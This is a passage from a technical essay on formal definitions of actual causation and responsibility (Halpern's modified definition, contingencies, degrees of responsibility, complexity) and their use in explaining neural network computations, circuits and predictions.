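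3. Impose only part of the contingency. If the outcome failed, the changed variables in that part would again be a smaller set that prevents it. If the part contains no changed variables, nothing differs from the actual run and the outcome occurs. So AC2(bᵘ) holds.

The converse is false, as the first switch shows. The modified definition is therefore at least as strict as the others, even if we count every part of a cause. The theorem doesn't establish how much stricter it is.

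### The five units again

In the five-unit network no unit feeds another, so freezing has no effect and only the choice of units to change matters. If each unit can only keep its value or go to 0, the results are:

| Units set to 0 | Margin | Output | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | yes | no |
| A and D | 1 | yes | no |
| B and C | 1 | yes | no |
| A and B | 0 | no | yes |
| A and C | 0 | no | yes |
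| B, C and D | 0 | no | yes |
| A, B and D | −1 | no | no, because A and B are enough |

The actual causes are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}. No single unit is a cause any more, but all four supporters, including D with its one point, are parts of causes. These are the same four units that the older definitions picked out. E belongs to no minimal set because switching it off only raises the margin.

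The match doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. In any network that adds up contributions from units that can only be on or off, a unit is part of a cause under the modified definition exactly when it is a cause under the updated one. Theorem 2.3 gives one direction. For the other, suppose a contingency makes X a cause under the updated definition, and S is the set of supporting units it switches off. With only S off, the output is still "yes", by AC2(bᵘ). With X off as well, it is "no", even if the contingency also switched off some opposing units, since turning those back on only lowers the margin. So S and X together contain a minimal set that changes the output, and X must be in it, because switching off units in S alone never changes the output.

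Here the modified definition adds information about which units go together. This is useful for five units, but the list of sets soon becomes unmanageable as the number of units grows. With 20 units contributing 1 each and a margin of 10, any 10 units form an actual cause. There are 184,756 such sets, and every unit is in half of them.

The modified definition does exclude more when values can vary by degrees. With the bias at +1 and the margin at 7, the older definitions count D as a cause once E can take any value. Under the modified definition, D is not even part of a cause, because it is never needed to change the output. Raising E to 9 is enough, and so is switching off A, B and C.

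Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to exclusions of this kind. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is the cause and Jane's is not part of it. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, both women would have had to act differently to save Bob, so Jane's dose becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done. In the river example, the older definitions also made one party's status depend on another's options, but with the opposite effect, since giving company A more options turned company B into a cause.

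Dyrkolbotn also replaces Julie with two people, Mary and Mia, who each give 99% of a dose. Jane's share of the poison is now smaller, but she is again part of a cause, because Bob survives if she and either of the others withhold their poison. This holds even if Jane gives only 1% of a dose. Without Mary's poison, Bob would still receive exactly one dose, and without Jane's as well, he would receive 99%. A network in which many units each contribute a little resembles this version more than the one with Julie, so minimality probably rules out few small contributors as parts of causes.

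This restriction can also exclude components that ought to count as causes. In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who shoots a victim together with a henchman who always does what the leader does. Either shot would kill. If the leader had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either and the victim would have lived, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. The henchman's shot is not a cause, because the leader's would still have killed the victim. It is not part of a cause either, because any set of shots whose removal saves the victim must include the leader's, and removing that shot is enough by itself. Rosenberg and Glymour call this verdict morally intolerable, but they accept it for a machine, where an engineer would replace the upstream component.

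A network is more like the machine, but a researcher who wants to know how it computes its answer also needs to identify the components that play the henchman's role. This structure is easy to find in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because each component adds its output to a running sum that reaches the final scores directly and also feeds later components. An early component can therefore drive a later one and also affect the scores directly.

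### The candidate's own value

The modified definition restricts the values of the other variables but not the contrast value. If activations in the five-unit network can take any non-negative value, raising E from 2 to 7 still turns the output to "no". E is then a cause on its own, and {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D} are still causes, so each of the five units is a cause or part of one.

In a language model, this freedom is almost enough by itself to make a last-layer neuron a cause. The neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed weight for each token, to the tokens' scores. If the activation rises far enough, the token with the largest weight gets the highest score. So if the activation has no upper limit, its actual value is a but-for cause of the output, unless the output is already that one token out of tens of thousands. If the activation can also fall without limit, this exception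 disappears, because the token with the lowest weight can then get the highest score. No contingency is involved, so AC2(aᵐ)'s restriction on contingencies does not exclude these causes.

Halpern's definition takes the range of each variable from the causal model, so the modeller has to decide which values are possible. This is trivial for a switch with three positions, but for an activation the modeller needs some reason to allow a value of 7 but not 700.

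### More facts to freeze

Adding variables between the candidate and the outcome can also make the definition more permissive. In the overdetermined forest fire, the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. Halpern's Example 3.6 adds three variables that record whether the fire arose from lightning only, from the match only, or from both. The forest burns if any of the three is 1, so it burns in exactly the same circumstances as before. Since both lightning and match occurred, "both" is 1 and the other two are 0. If we hold "match only" at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, "both" becomes 0, "lightning only" stays at 0, and "match only" cannot rise to 1 as it otherwise would, so the forest does not burn. The lightning is therefore a cause in its own right and, by the same argument, so is the match.

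The five-unit network can be extended in the same way. Let s be the sum that used to be the margin, and put two more units between A–E and the output:

P = max(0, s − 4)

Q = max(0, s − 10P)

The output is "yes" if P + Q is above 0. P responds when the sum of A to E is high. Q can make the output "yes" at lower sums, but P suppresses Q whenever P is clearly active. For every setting of A to E, the output is the same as in the original network.

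| Change | s | P | Q | Output | Output with Q frozen at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| A off | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | no |
| B or C off | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | no |
| D off | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes | no |
| E off | 7 | 3 | 0 | yes | yes |

Q was silent in the actual run, so the tester may freeze it at 0. Each of A, B, C and D is then a cause by itself. D previously had to be combined with B and C, but with Q frozen, removing D's single point is enough to silence P.

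Deep networks contain many units like Q. GPT-2's backup heads behave similarly, and any unit that is inactive on one input may become active when something earlier changes. The tester can freeze each of these units at its actual value. Forbidding such freezing altogether would be a mistake, because Suzy's throw counts as a cause only if the tester can freeze Billy's miss.

The units can also be active. Suppose that removing a component changes the activations of 10,000 neurons in the last layer. Half of the changes raise the margin by 0.001 each and half lower it by 0.001 each, so the net effect is zero. If the tester freezes the 5,000 neurons whose changes would raise the margin and lets the others respond, the margin falls by 5, which is enough to change the output of a network with a margin of 5. Every frozen activation has its actual value, so the component passes the modified test even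 though removing it alone leaves the output score unchanged.

Lee and Bareinboim object to the same thing in a simpler case. A switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light is on if either circuit is live. The light is on whichever way the switch is set, so the switch seems to affect only how the light comes on. The modified definition counts the switch's position as a cause, because the tester can freeze the unused circuit at "off" and then move the switch. They argue that a definition cannot separate this case from Suzy's unless the model includes intermediate variables that trace how the outcome came about. Their own definition lets the tester hold a variable fixed only if changing the candidate cause would not change that variable. This rules out freezing Q, since Q changes when D is removed. It also rules out freezing Billy's miss, so they let the tester stop Billy from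 throwing in order to count Suzy's throw as a cause. This brings back the non-actual values that Halpern had removed.

### Verdicts that change with the variables

Halpern defends the result of Example 3.6 as a feature of the definition and "not a bug". A modeller who includes variables for how the fire arose evidently cares about that, and the lightning did contribute to how it arose. If the model's one extra variable is "match only", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern accepts that too, because a modeller who chooses such a model is expressing an interest in whether the lightning was responsible.

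The defence builds on *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), in which Halpern argued that many alleged counterexamples leave out part of the story. The three-switch lamp also lights exactly when some position is unoccupied. If it works by detecting unoccupied positions, the first switch, at 1, helps to keep position 0 empty, and it seems reasonable to call it a cause. A model with one variable for each unoccupied position counts the switch as a cause, while a model with one variable for each matching pair does not. The modified definition agrees with both verdicts, although the lamp responds to its switches identically in the two models.

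Part of this defence works better for neurons than for lamps. The lamp's extra variables may not correspond to anything physical, whereas P and Q exist in the network and can be inspected. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and a theory of their internal causes should distinguish them. But the other part of the defence fails. Q is in the model because training produced it, not because someone wanted to express an interest in how the answer arose. A researcher who includes every neuron has not decided that a change of route matters as much as a change of answer. If the researcher instead treats Q as part of the output's equation, D becomes part of a cause again.

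The same paper asks whether verdicts eventually settle down as a model becomes more detailed. Halpern considers only additions that leave the result of every intervention on the old variables unchanged, as adding P and Q does. Under the updated definition the verdict can still switch back and forth without end. The construction starts with two unconnected events, X = 1 and Y = 1:

1. Add a variable V₁ whose actual value is 1, and let Y be 0 only if X and V₁ are both 0. X = 1 is now a cause of Y = 1, under the contingency that V₁ is 0.
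2. Add R₁, which copies V₁. Let Y be 0 if X, V₁ and R₁ are all 0, or if X is 1 while V₁ and R₁ differ. The contingency no longer works. With X at 1 and V₁ at 0, returning R₁ to its actual value of 1 makes the pair differ, so Y is 0 and the sufficiency clause rejects it. X = 1 is not a cause.
3. Add V₂, which makes X = 1 a cause again, then R₂, and so on.

The modified definition is more stable in one respect. Halpern proves that additions of this kind don't change the truth of any statement about interventions on the old variables. The modified definition's test for a single-variable cause is such a statement, so an event that passes it still passes no matter how many variables the modeller adds in this way. Adding variables can, however, turn other components into causes in their own right, as it did with D.

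Being part of a cause is not stable in this way. In the first step above, X and V₁ together form a cause under the modified definition. After the second step, changing V₁ with R₁ frozen is enough without X, so X is no longer part of a cause. Adding V₂ makes X part of a cause again, together with V₂, and adding R₂ reverses this. X can therefore keep gaining and losing this status endlessly as variables are added, and it is the status that all four supporters have in the original five-unit network. Similarly, an attention head found to be part of a cause in a model whose variables are heads may not remain one when neurons are added.

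Learned features raise a different problem, because they usually replace neurons as the variables instead of joining them. Suppose two neurons both have activation 1, and the output is "yes" if the first is above 0. The second neuron is irrelevant. The same layer can also be described by the second neuron's activation and the difference between the two (the first minus the second), which is 0. The first activation is the sum of these numbers, so setting the second neuron to 0 while holding the difference at 0 also sets the first to 0 and changes the output to "no". The second neuron is now a but-for cause. The philosopher Ned Hall used an example with this structure and called the result "plainly silly". Halpern replies with a story in which it makes sense. A vote tabulator learns Edward's preference, learns from someone else that Betty's is the same, and works out Betty's from the two. There,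 the report about Edward helps cause the record for Betty.

Halpern's reply works because the two stories describe different chains of events. The two descriptions of the layer, however, refer to the same computation, and a researcher can carry out both interventions on it. Both verdicts are correct as long as each specifies what was held fixed, so "this feature caused the answer" is incomplete.

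Halpern doesn't regard the endless switching as a practical problem. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. After a few such lessons, most newly noticed variables matter only in very unusual circumstances, since otherwise people would have noticed them sooner. Halpern also shows, under assumptions he admits are strong, that the switching stops if contingencies have to be sufficiently normal. But people have long experience with rocks and bottles, whereas a researcher who moves from GPT-2's 144 heads to its neurons adds tens of thousands of variables at once, and nobody has had the chance to find out which of them matter on ordinary inputs.

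### Real values in an unreal combination

Freezing a component can produce a state that never occurs, even though it is supposed to keep the test close to what happened. When the tester removes D and freezes Q at 0, its value in the actual run, the sum is 4 and P is also 0. Q's equation gives 4 in this case, so no input puts the extended network into this state.

The rock-throwing example has the same difficulty. In the witness world for Suzy's throw, Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses. Dyrkolbotn points out that this is impossible according to the model, in which Billy never misses. Rosenberg and Glymour add that the plain modified definition correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause only if we ignore whether the state is normal. Halpern treats such an intervention as a malfunction, such as a faulty connection in a circuit. This is reasonable for rocks and wires, since a good thrower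 sometimes misses. But a network's arithmetic doesn't malfunction in this way, so the state with Q at 0 occurs only if an experimenter sets it.

The 10,000 neurons are a more serious case. Half of them have their activations from the run with the component present, and the other half have theirs from the run with it absent. This combination occurs in neither run, and the tester chose it because it changes the answer.

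## Limits on how many components a contingency may change

Few people would accept a causal claim that depends on freezing 5,000 carefully chosen neurons. One remedy is to give a cause less weight the more components its contingency includes, or to stop counting it as a cause once that number passes some limit.

### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a count of this kind in 2004. It separates an 11–0 election win from a 6–5 win, which the yes-or-no definitions treat alike. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* explains, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome as 0 if the event is not a cause, and otherwise as

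1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that the tester has to change before the outcome depends on the event. In a 6–5 win, k is 0 and each of the six voters has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters have to switch sides before one vote decides the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

In the five-unit network with on/off units, A, B and C each need one other unit switched off, so they score 1/2. D needs two others switched off, so it scores 1/3. E is not a cause and scores 0. The scores rank D below the other supporters, which a yes-or-no verdict could not do, but they are coarse. A and B score the same although A contributes more, and A scores only 1.5 times as much as D although it contributes three times as much.

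The modified definition doesn't let the tester change other variables, so it needs a different count. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the form from Halpern's 2016 book, 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause that the event belongs to and |W| is the number the tester freezes. The tester picks the cause and witness with the smallest total. A and B form a cause with nothing frozen, so each scores 1/2, and D scores 1/3 as a member of {B, C, D}. In a network that adds up on/off units, the two forms always agree, because the other members of a unit's smallest cause are also its smallest contingency.

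Chockler and Halpern count only variables whose values change, so freezing a variable doesn't lower responsibility, while the modified count includes frozen variables too. If the tester may hold Billy's miss fixed, Suzy's throw has responsibility 1 by Chockler and Halpern's count and 1/2 by the modified one. The component that passed because the tester froze 5,000 neurons scores 1 by the first count and 1/5,001 by the second. A size limit can exclude this component, but only if frozen components count towards the limit. The limit is much less effective at excluding a single backup unit. In the extended network with P and Q, freezing Q alone makes D a cause, so D scores 1/2, the same as A.

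Responsibility concerns a single run. Chockler and Halpern define "degree of blame" as the expected responsibility over the situations an agent considers possible. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A researcher could average a component's responsibility over many inputs, but an average of 1/10 would be ambiguous. Changing the component might be enough to change the answer on a tenth of the inputs, or it might change the answer on every input but only if nine other components change too.

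### Where to put the cut-off

Every cause has a positive degree of responsibility, so the measure excludes nothing until someone chooses a cut-off. Consider a network of a million equal units that outputs "yes" if more than 500,000 are active, on an input that activates 750,000. The tester has to switch off 249,999 active units before another one can decide the output, so each active unit has responsibility 1/250,000. That seems a fair score for such a small contributor. But a cut-off of 100 components, or even 100,000, would leave this "yes" without any causes. It would also reject every cause under the modified definition, because each of those is a set of 250,000 units.

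On another input that activates only 500,001 units, each active unit would be a but-for cause with responsibility 1. Each unit does exactly what it did before, but its responsibility is higher because the margin is smaller. For units that contribute equally, k + 1 is the margin divided by one unit's contribution, rounded up. A fixed cut-off therefore finds individual causes when the network is close to giving a different answer and none when many units agree. This is useful for finding what could easily have changed the answer but much less useful for finding what produced it, because the best-supported answers would have no causes.

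The count also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Suppose A is really three neurons that contribute 1 each. Before the split, switching off A was enough to make B decisive. Now the researcher needs two changes, such as switching off C and D, so B's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though B has not changed. A limit of three components also allows much larger changes when the components are attention heads than when they are neurons.

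Some purposes do suggest a limit. An engineer who can replace at most three parts has good reason to ignore causes that involve more. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) points out that people are more likely to understand and act on small sets. These are reasons to report small causes first, but they don't rule out a large set of weak contributors as a cause.

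### A size limit without a limit on values

Limiting how many components a contingency may change also doesn't limit how far it may change each one. The next table repeats the five-unit calculation under the updated definition, first with on/off units and then with activations that can take any non-negative value.

| Unit | Smallest contingency, on/off | Responsibility | Contingency using E, any non-negative value | Responsibility |
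|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B off | 1/2 | E raised to 4 | 1/2 |
| B | A off | 1/2 | E raised to 5 | 1/2 |
| C | A off | 1/2 | E raised to 5 | 1/2 |
| D | B and C off | 1/3 | E raised to 6 | 1/2 |
| E | none works | 0 | none needed | 1 |

Raising E to 6 lowers the margin to 1, and D's single point then decides the output. Changing E alone can make any unit that supports the "yes" decisive, so D's score rises to equal A's. E, the only unit that counted against the "yes", now has the highest responsibility for it, with a score of 1, because raising E to 7 turns the output to "no". The modified definition keeps D at 1/3, since E cannot change as part of D's contingency, but it also gives E a score of 1.

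In a deep network, the last-layer neuron U can play the same role as E, so every component that can lower the margin at all has a responsibility of at least 1/2 under the updated definition. Only a cut-off that allows no changes to other components would exclude any of them, and that is the but-for test. In the million-unit network, adding one opposing unit with an unlimited activation would raise each active unit's responsibility from 1/250,000 to 1/2.

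Halpern describes the same effect in an election where one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If neither can split their votes, the voter with 3 is not a cause of the win. If the voter with 8 can split them 4–4, the voter with 3 becomes decisive and has responsibility 1/2. The same holds if the two voters control 1,000 votes and 1 vote instead.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* concedes that the definition is "naive" and suggests several alternatives. Replacing 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ would give lower scores when the contingency is large, but it wouldn't help here, because both formulas give 1/2 when k is 1. Halpern also considers giving the variables weights, which the modeller would have to supply. A third alternative is to count how many of the possible changes make the candidate decisive. The larger voter can change their vote in eight ways, and three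 of these (giving the winner 3, 4 or 5 votes) make the smaller voter decisive, so that voter would score 3/8. Halpern cites experiments in which people's judgments of responsibility roughly followed the number of changes needed, and later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive.

Halpern did not explore this third suggestion further, but it works quite well on the five units. If E can take any value from 0 to 20, D is decisive when E is at least 6 and below 7, which is a twentieth of the range. A is decisive when E is at least 4 and below 7, which is three twentieths. The supporters' scores are now proportional to their contributions. But they still depend on choosing 20 as the upper limit and on treating all values up to 20 as equally likely. If E never rises above 3 when the network runs on real inputs, these scores are based on situations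 that never occur.

### The cost of checking

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under the modified definition, a witness is a certificate that a single component is a cause. A tester who has the witness can confirm it by freezing the listed components, writing in the contrast value and running the network once. A "no" answer has no comparable certificate, because the tester has to exclude every possible witness to show that a component is not a cause.

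Halpern proves that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for solving it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. The proof builds a causal model from a logical formula whose variables X₁ to Xₙ can each be true (1) or false (0). These variables all copy an added variable X₀, and the outcome variable Y is 1 if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. In the actual run, everything is 0. If the tester sets X₀ to 1, the frozen variables stay at 0 and the others become 1. Choosing which variables to freeze is therefore the same as choosing an assignment of values, and X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A neural network can compute such a formula, so the problem is hard for networks too.

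The other versions of the problem need more than a witness.

| Definition | Complexity | What the tester must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original, single-variable causes | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Some contingency works, and the outcome survives every reset under it |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | The same for the updated clause, and no smaller set passes |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete | Some witness exists, and no smaller set has one |
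| Modified, single-variable causes | NP-complete | Some witness exists |

Halpern takes the first two results from earlier work and proves the last two. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Under the original definition, the choice is the contingency and the replies are the resets in AC2(b). A witness for AC2(a) alone proves little, because even a tester given the right contingency must still check it against a potentially huge number of resets.

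The D classes combine a "yes" problem with a "no" problem. A standard D₁ᴾ example asks whether the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph has exactly k members, which requires finding a group of k and excluding any larger one. For a cause with several variables, the tester similarly has to find one witness for the whole set and exclude every witness for its smaller parts. (Strobel and colleagues give D₂ᴾ as the class for the modified definition, but that is the class for the updated one.)

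Limiting how many components a contingency may change makes the search much shorter. For one attention head in the smallest GPT-2, there are only 10,297 sets of at most two other heads, and 487,488 sets of at most three. A researcher could run all of these for a few contrast values. But for one feedforward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on a ten-token prompt, there are about 10¹³ pairs of other neurons. These figures are for the modified definition, and the older definitions allow many more contingencies.

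### Tracing causes backwards

Two groups published exact algorithms for the modified definition in 2026. Both return every minimal cause, so they can also establish that an event is not a cause. Woydt and colleagues call theirs TrAC, for Tracing Actual Causes. Instead of trying out changes and watching the outcome, it starts from the opposite outcome and works backwards:

1. Take the outcome that did not happen and trace it back through the structural equations. This gives the set of all combinations of values that would have produced it.
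2. Generate sets of variables on which to intervene. Start with the outcome variable and repeatedly either keep a variable or replace it with the variables that feed it directly, dropping any that are not needed.
3. For each set, update the combinations from step 1 to allow for the intervention. Then split the set in every possible way into a candidate cause and a frozen part.
4. Check whether any of these combinations has the actual background conditions and the actual values of the frozen part. If so, the candidate satisfies AC2.
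5. Discard any candidate that contains a smaller successful one.

In the rock-throwing story, the opposite outcome is an unbroken bottle, so neither rock can hit. One of the sets in step 2 contains Suzy's throw and Billy's hit. With Billy's hit frozen at 0, some combination has Suzy not throwing and the bottle intact, so her throw passes. The algorithm returns her throw and her rock's hit as the only causes, each with responsibility 1/2. It doesn't need to try contrast values one at a time, because step 1 collected all the values that work.

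The disadvantage of the basic method is that it needs a lot of memory, because it stores combinations of values for the whole model, and each extra two-valued variable doubles their number. Woydt and colleagues ran TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 variables and solved all of them, although the densest 15-variable models took 773 seconds on average. With 16 variables, TrAC ran out of memory on a computer with 32 GB. The number of checks in step 4 can grow as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome. If the tester limits the size of the sets in step 2, the number of checks grows only polynomially, but the stored combinations can still fill the memory.

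### Bounding many contingencies at once

The algorithm by Strobel and colleagues, CausEx-BaB, explains a neural network's prediction in terms of its input features. The features are yes-or-no variables, and a separate causal model describes how they affect one another. In the paper's running example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats any score of at least 0.5 as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The algorithm searches for causes as follows:

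1. Go through the candidate sets in order of size, skipping any that contain a cause already found.
2. Flip the features in the candidate set. Mark every other feature as undecided, meaning that it may either respond naturally or stay frozen at its actual value.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the network's output that hold for every way of settling the undecided features.
4. If both bounds are on the same side as the original prediction, no contingency in this group works, so discard the whole group. If both are on the other side, every contingency in the group works, so record the smallest.
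5. Otherwise pick one undecided feature, make one group where it responds and another where it is frozen, and return to step 3 for each.
6. Continue after the first success, but drop any group that cannot contain a smaller contingency than the best so far.

Flipping high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause without any contingency. Negative cash flow is a cause if unsecured exposure is held fixed. For high income, the first bounds on the score are 0.08 and 1.00, which are too wide to show whether it is a cause. The algorithm then splits the contingencies into four groups by two features, and the score stays on the high-risk side in every group. These four calculations rule out all 16 contingencies, which proves that high income is not a cause by itself.

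The team tested CausEx-BaB on random causal models, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. It completed every run with up to 28 features. Each feature can be in the candidate cause, frozen or left to respond, so 28 features have 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, possible arrangements. Checking arrangements one by one succeeded up to 20 features, with a median of 92 seconds compared with 5.8 for CausEx-BaB. It timed out on every run with 22 or more features.

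Of the 115 runs that CausEx-BaB completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. Nearly 30% had at least 15 minimal causes. A search that stops at the first cause it finds will therefore usually miss others.

The causes were also often large, so a size limit would exclude many of them. Of 10,885 minimal causes, only 1.7% had one or two features and 18.5% had five or fewer. A limit of eight would have kept 59.4%. These were random models, so a trained network might have a different distribution, and the limit applied to the cause, not to its contingency. A limit of eight is still tempting because, with it, the algorithm completed almost every run up to 38 features.

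Because the algorithm finds the smallest contingency for each cause, Strobel and colleagues also compute a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of frozen features. This matches Halpern's formula for the modified definition when the cause is a single variable, but not when it is larger, because it doesn't count the other variables in the cause. For example, {B, C, D} needs no contingency and would score 1, although D scores 1/3 under Halpern's formula.

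None of the variables in these tests was a hidden unit. With ten input features, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely affected the running time, because hidden units only add to the arithmetic in step 3. Treating the 480 hidden units of the team's standard network as on/off variables would give about 10²²⁹ arrangements. Real activations are continuous, and Strobel and colleagues note that the exact search is no longer finite with continuous variables.

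### Causes that ignore how features are related

Strobel and colleagues' case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network on 20 yes-or-no features to flag households whose benefit decisions might contain errors. Ten of these features, such as whether a household has an elderly or disabled member, follow from the other ten under federal rules. The network was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%), but its decisions still have causes. It flagged 11 distinct profiles in the test data.

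The algorithm found a median of 23 minimal causes per profile with the rules in the causal model, and 50 when the team treated all 20 features as independent. Of the 1,118 causes found with independent features, 14.8% matched a cause from the model with the rules. The paper calls another 14.9% spurious because the change no longer removed the flag once the ten derived features were recalculated.

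This use of "spurious" is stricter than the modified definition. Treating the features as independent has the same effect as freezing every feature outside the candidate cause at its actual value, which the modified definition permits. All 1,118 sets therefore satisfy AC2 even with the rules in place, and a set can fail to be a cause only if a smaller set within it also satisfies AC2. For a second applicant in the paper's loan example, high expenses and unsecured exposure together are a cause, but only if negative cash flow stays frozen. If the cash flow is recalculated, the applicant remains high risk, so this correct cause would fail the case study's test.

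The objection behind the label is still reasonable. To find such a cause, the tester might remove a household's only elderly member while keeping the feature "has an elderly or disabled member" at yes, a combination no real household could have. Limiting the contingency's size doesn't prevent this, since the test needs only one change and one frozen feature.

### What makes a circuit minimal

Researchers who search for circuits also want small sets of components, but they test a set by keeping it and replacing everything else. The set is a faithful circuit if the answer stays the same, whereas it is a cause if changing it changes the answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal. The weakest comes from Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham's work on the complexity of circuit discovery.

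- Quasi-minimal: the circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components makes it unfaithful.
- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate four kinds of minimality with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and it always equals x₂. In order, the components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, "exactly one input is 1" twice, and a constant 0. The full set of six is quasi-minimal because removing the first component changes the output, although the constant does nothing. The first three components are locally minimal because removing any one of them changes the output, even though removing both copies of x₁ does not. One copy of x₁ with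 one "exactly one input is 1" component is subset-minimal, and the first component alone is cardinally minimal.

AC3, the minimality clause for actual causes, corresponds to subset-minimality. A common greedy search goes through the components once and removes each one that the circuit doesn't need. In general, this guarantees only that at least one circuit reached during the search is quasi-minimal. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests may grow with the square of the number of components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the number of components.

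The greedy search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The five-unit network isn't monotonic because of E. With every other unit at 0, A alone gives a margin of 2 and the output "yes", but A and E together give 0 and "no". If the search tries to remove the units in the order A to E, it removes A, keeps B and C, and removes D and E. It returns {B, C}, although either B or C alone would be enough, because it had to keep both while E was still on and didn't recheck them after removing E.

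Hadad and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, monotonicity holds if the test covers a range of replacement activations. One condition is that if the network can reach two sets of activations, it can also reach any set that takes some values from one and the rest from the other. The extended network fails this condition because it can reach D at 0 with A, B, C and E at their actual values, and it can reach Q at 0, but it can't reach both at once. Ordinary trained networks contain many such dependencies between layers.

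The range of replacement values also matters in practice. The team searched for circuits in four small image-recognition networks, replacing the other components with zeros. Only 38% to 58% of these circuits remained faithful for every activation the other components could take on slightly altered inputs. Circuits that the team verified over the whole range were about the same size, but verification took about three minutes to an hour and a half per circuit, while the search with zeros took a fraction of a second.

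### Results of an incomplete search

A search with a size limit can still prove that every faithful circuit must include at least one component from a particular set. Hadad and colleagues call such a set a blocking set. If all of its components are removed, no circuit made from the rest is faithful. If E always stays on, the minimal blocking sets in the five-unit network are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}, which are also its actual causes. The smallest sets that share a unit with all three, such as {A, B} and {B, C}, have two units and are the smallest faithful circuits.

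Suppose the search stops at blocking sets of two units. It finds {A, B} and {A, C}, which both contain A, so a faithful circuit needs at least one unit. But A is not faithful by itself when E is on, and the true minimum is two. A size-limited search therefore gives a lower bound on circuit size, and the bound is exact if the set it proposes is faithful. Hadad and colleagues used a limit of three in their experiments. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit the same size as the bound, which proved that no smaller one existed.

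The same reasoning applies to degrees of responsibility. If a search finds a contingency with k components, the candidate's responsibility is at least 1/(k + 1), even if the search was greedy. If a complete search of all contingencies with up to s components finds none, the responsibility is at most 1/(s + 2). A failed greedy search doesn't establish an upper bound, because it may have skipped a contingency that works. For D, switching off each other unit in turn shows that the responsibility is at most 1/3, and switching off B and C together shows that it is exactly 1/3. The upper bound holds only if the units are on/off. If E can take other values, a complete search of single-unit contingencies has to include them, and setting E to 6 makes D decisive.

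## Excluding contingencies that are less normal than what happened

A contingency that changes only one variable can still be far-fetched. Suppose an assassin has poison ready for a victim's coffee but decides not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and lives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, since there was no poison for it to neutralise. The updated definition counts it as a cause because, if the assassin had used the poison, the victim would have lived with the antidote and died without it.

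### Same equations, different verdicts

Philosophers call this story bogus prevention. Let NP be 1 if there is no poison, AN be 1 if there is an antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then

VS = max(NP, AN)

The forest fire in which either lightning or a match is enough has the same equation, and every variable is 1 in both stories. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values therefore has to treat the antidote like the lightning, but people call only the lightning a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism and conclude that the equations alone are not enough to determine which events are causes.

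The modified definition reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The antidote is no longer a cause by itself, because the victim survives without it when there is no poison. But the antidote and the assassin's restraint together form a cause, just as the lightning and the match do. Halpern finds this verdict fairly reasonable, but allows that an event everyone expected may not need a cause.

### The normality condition

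Halpern and Hitchcock solve this by adding a ranking of worlds to the model. A world gives a value to every endogenous variable, and it doesn't have to obey the equations. An extended causal model consists of the variables, the equations and a partial preorder ⪰ on worlds, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. The preorder is partial because two worlds may be incomparable, meaning that the modeller isn't prepared to rank them, even as equally normal.

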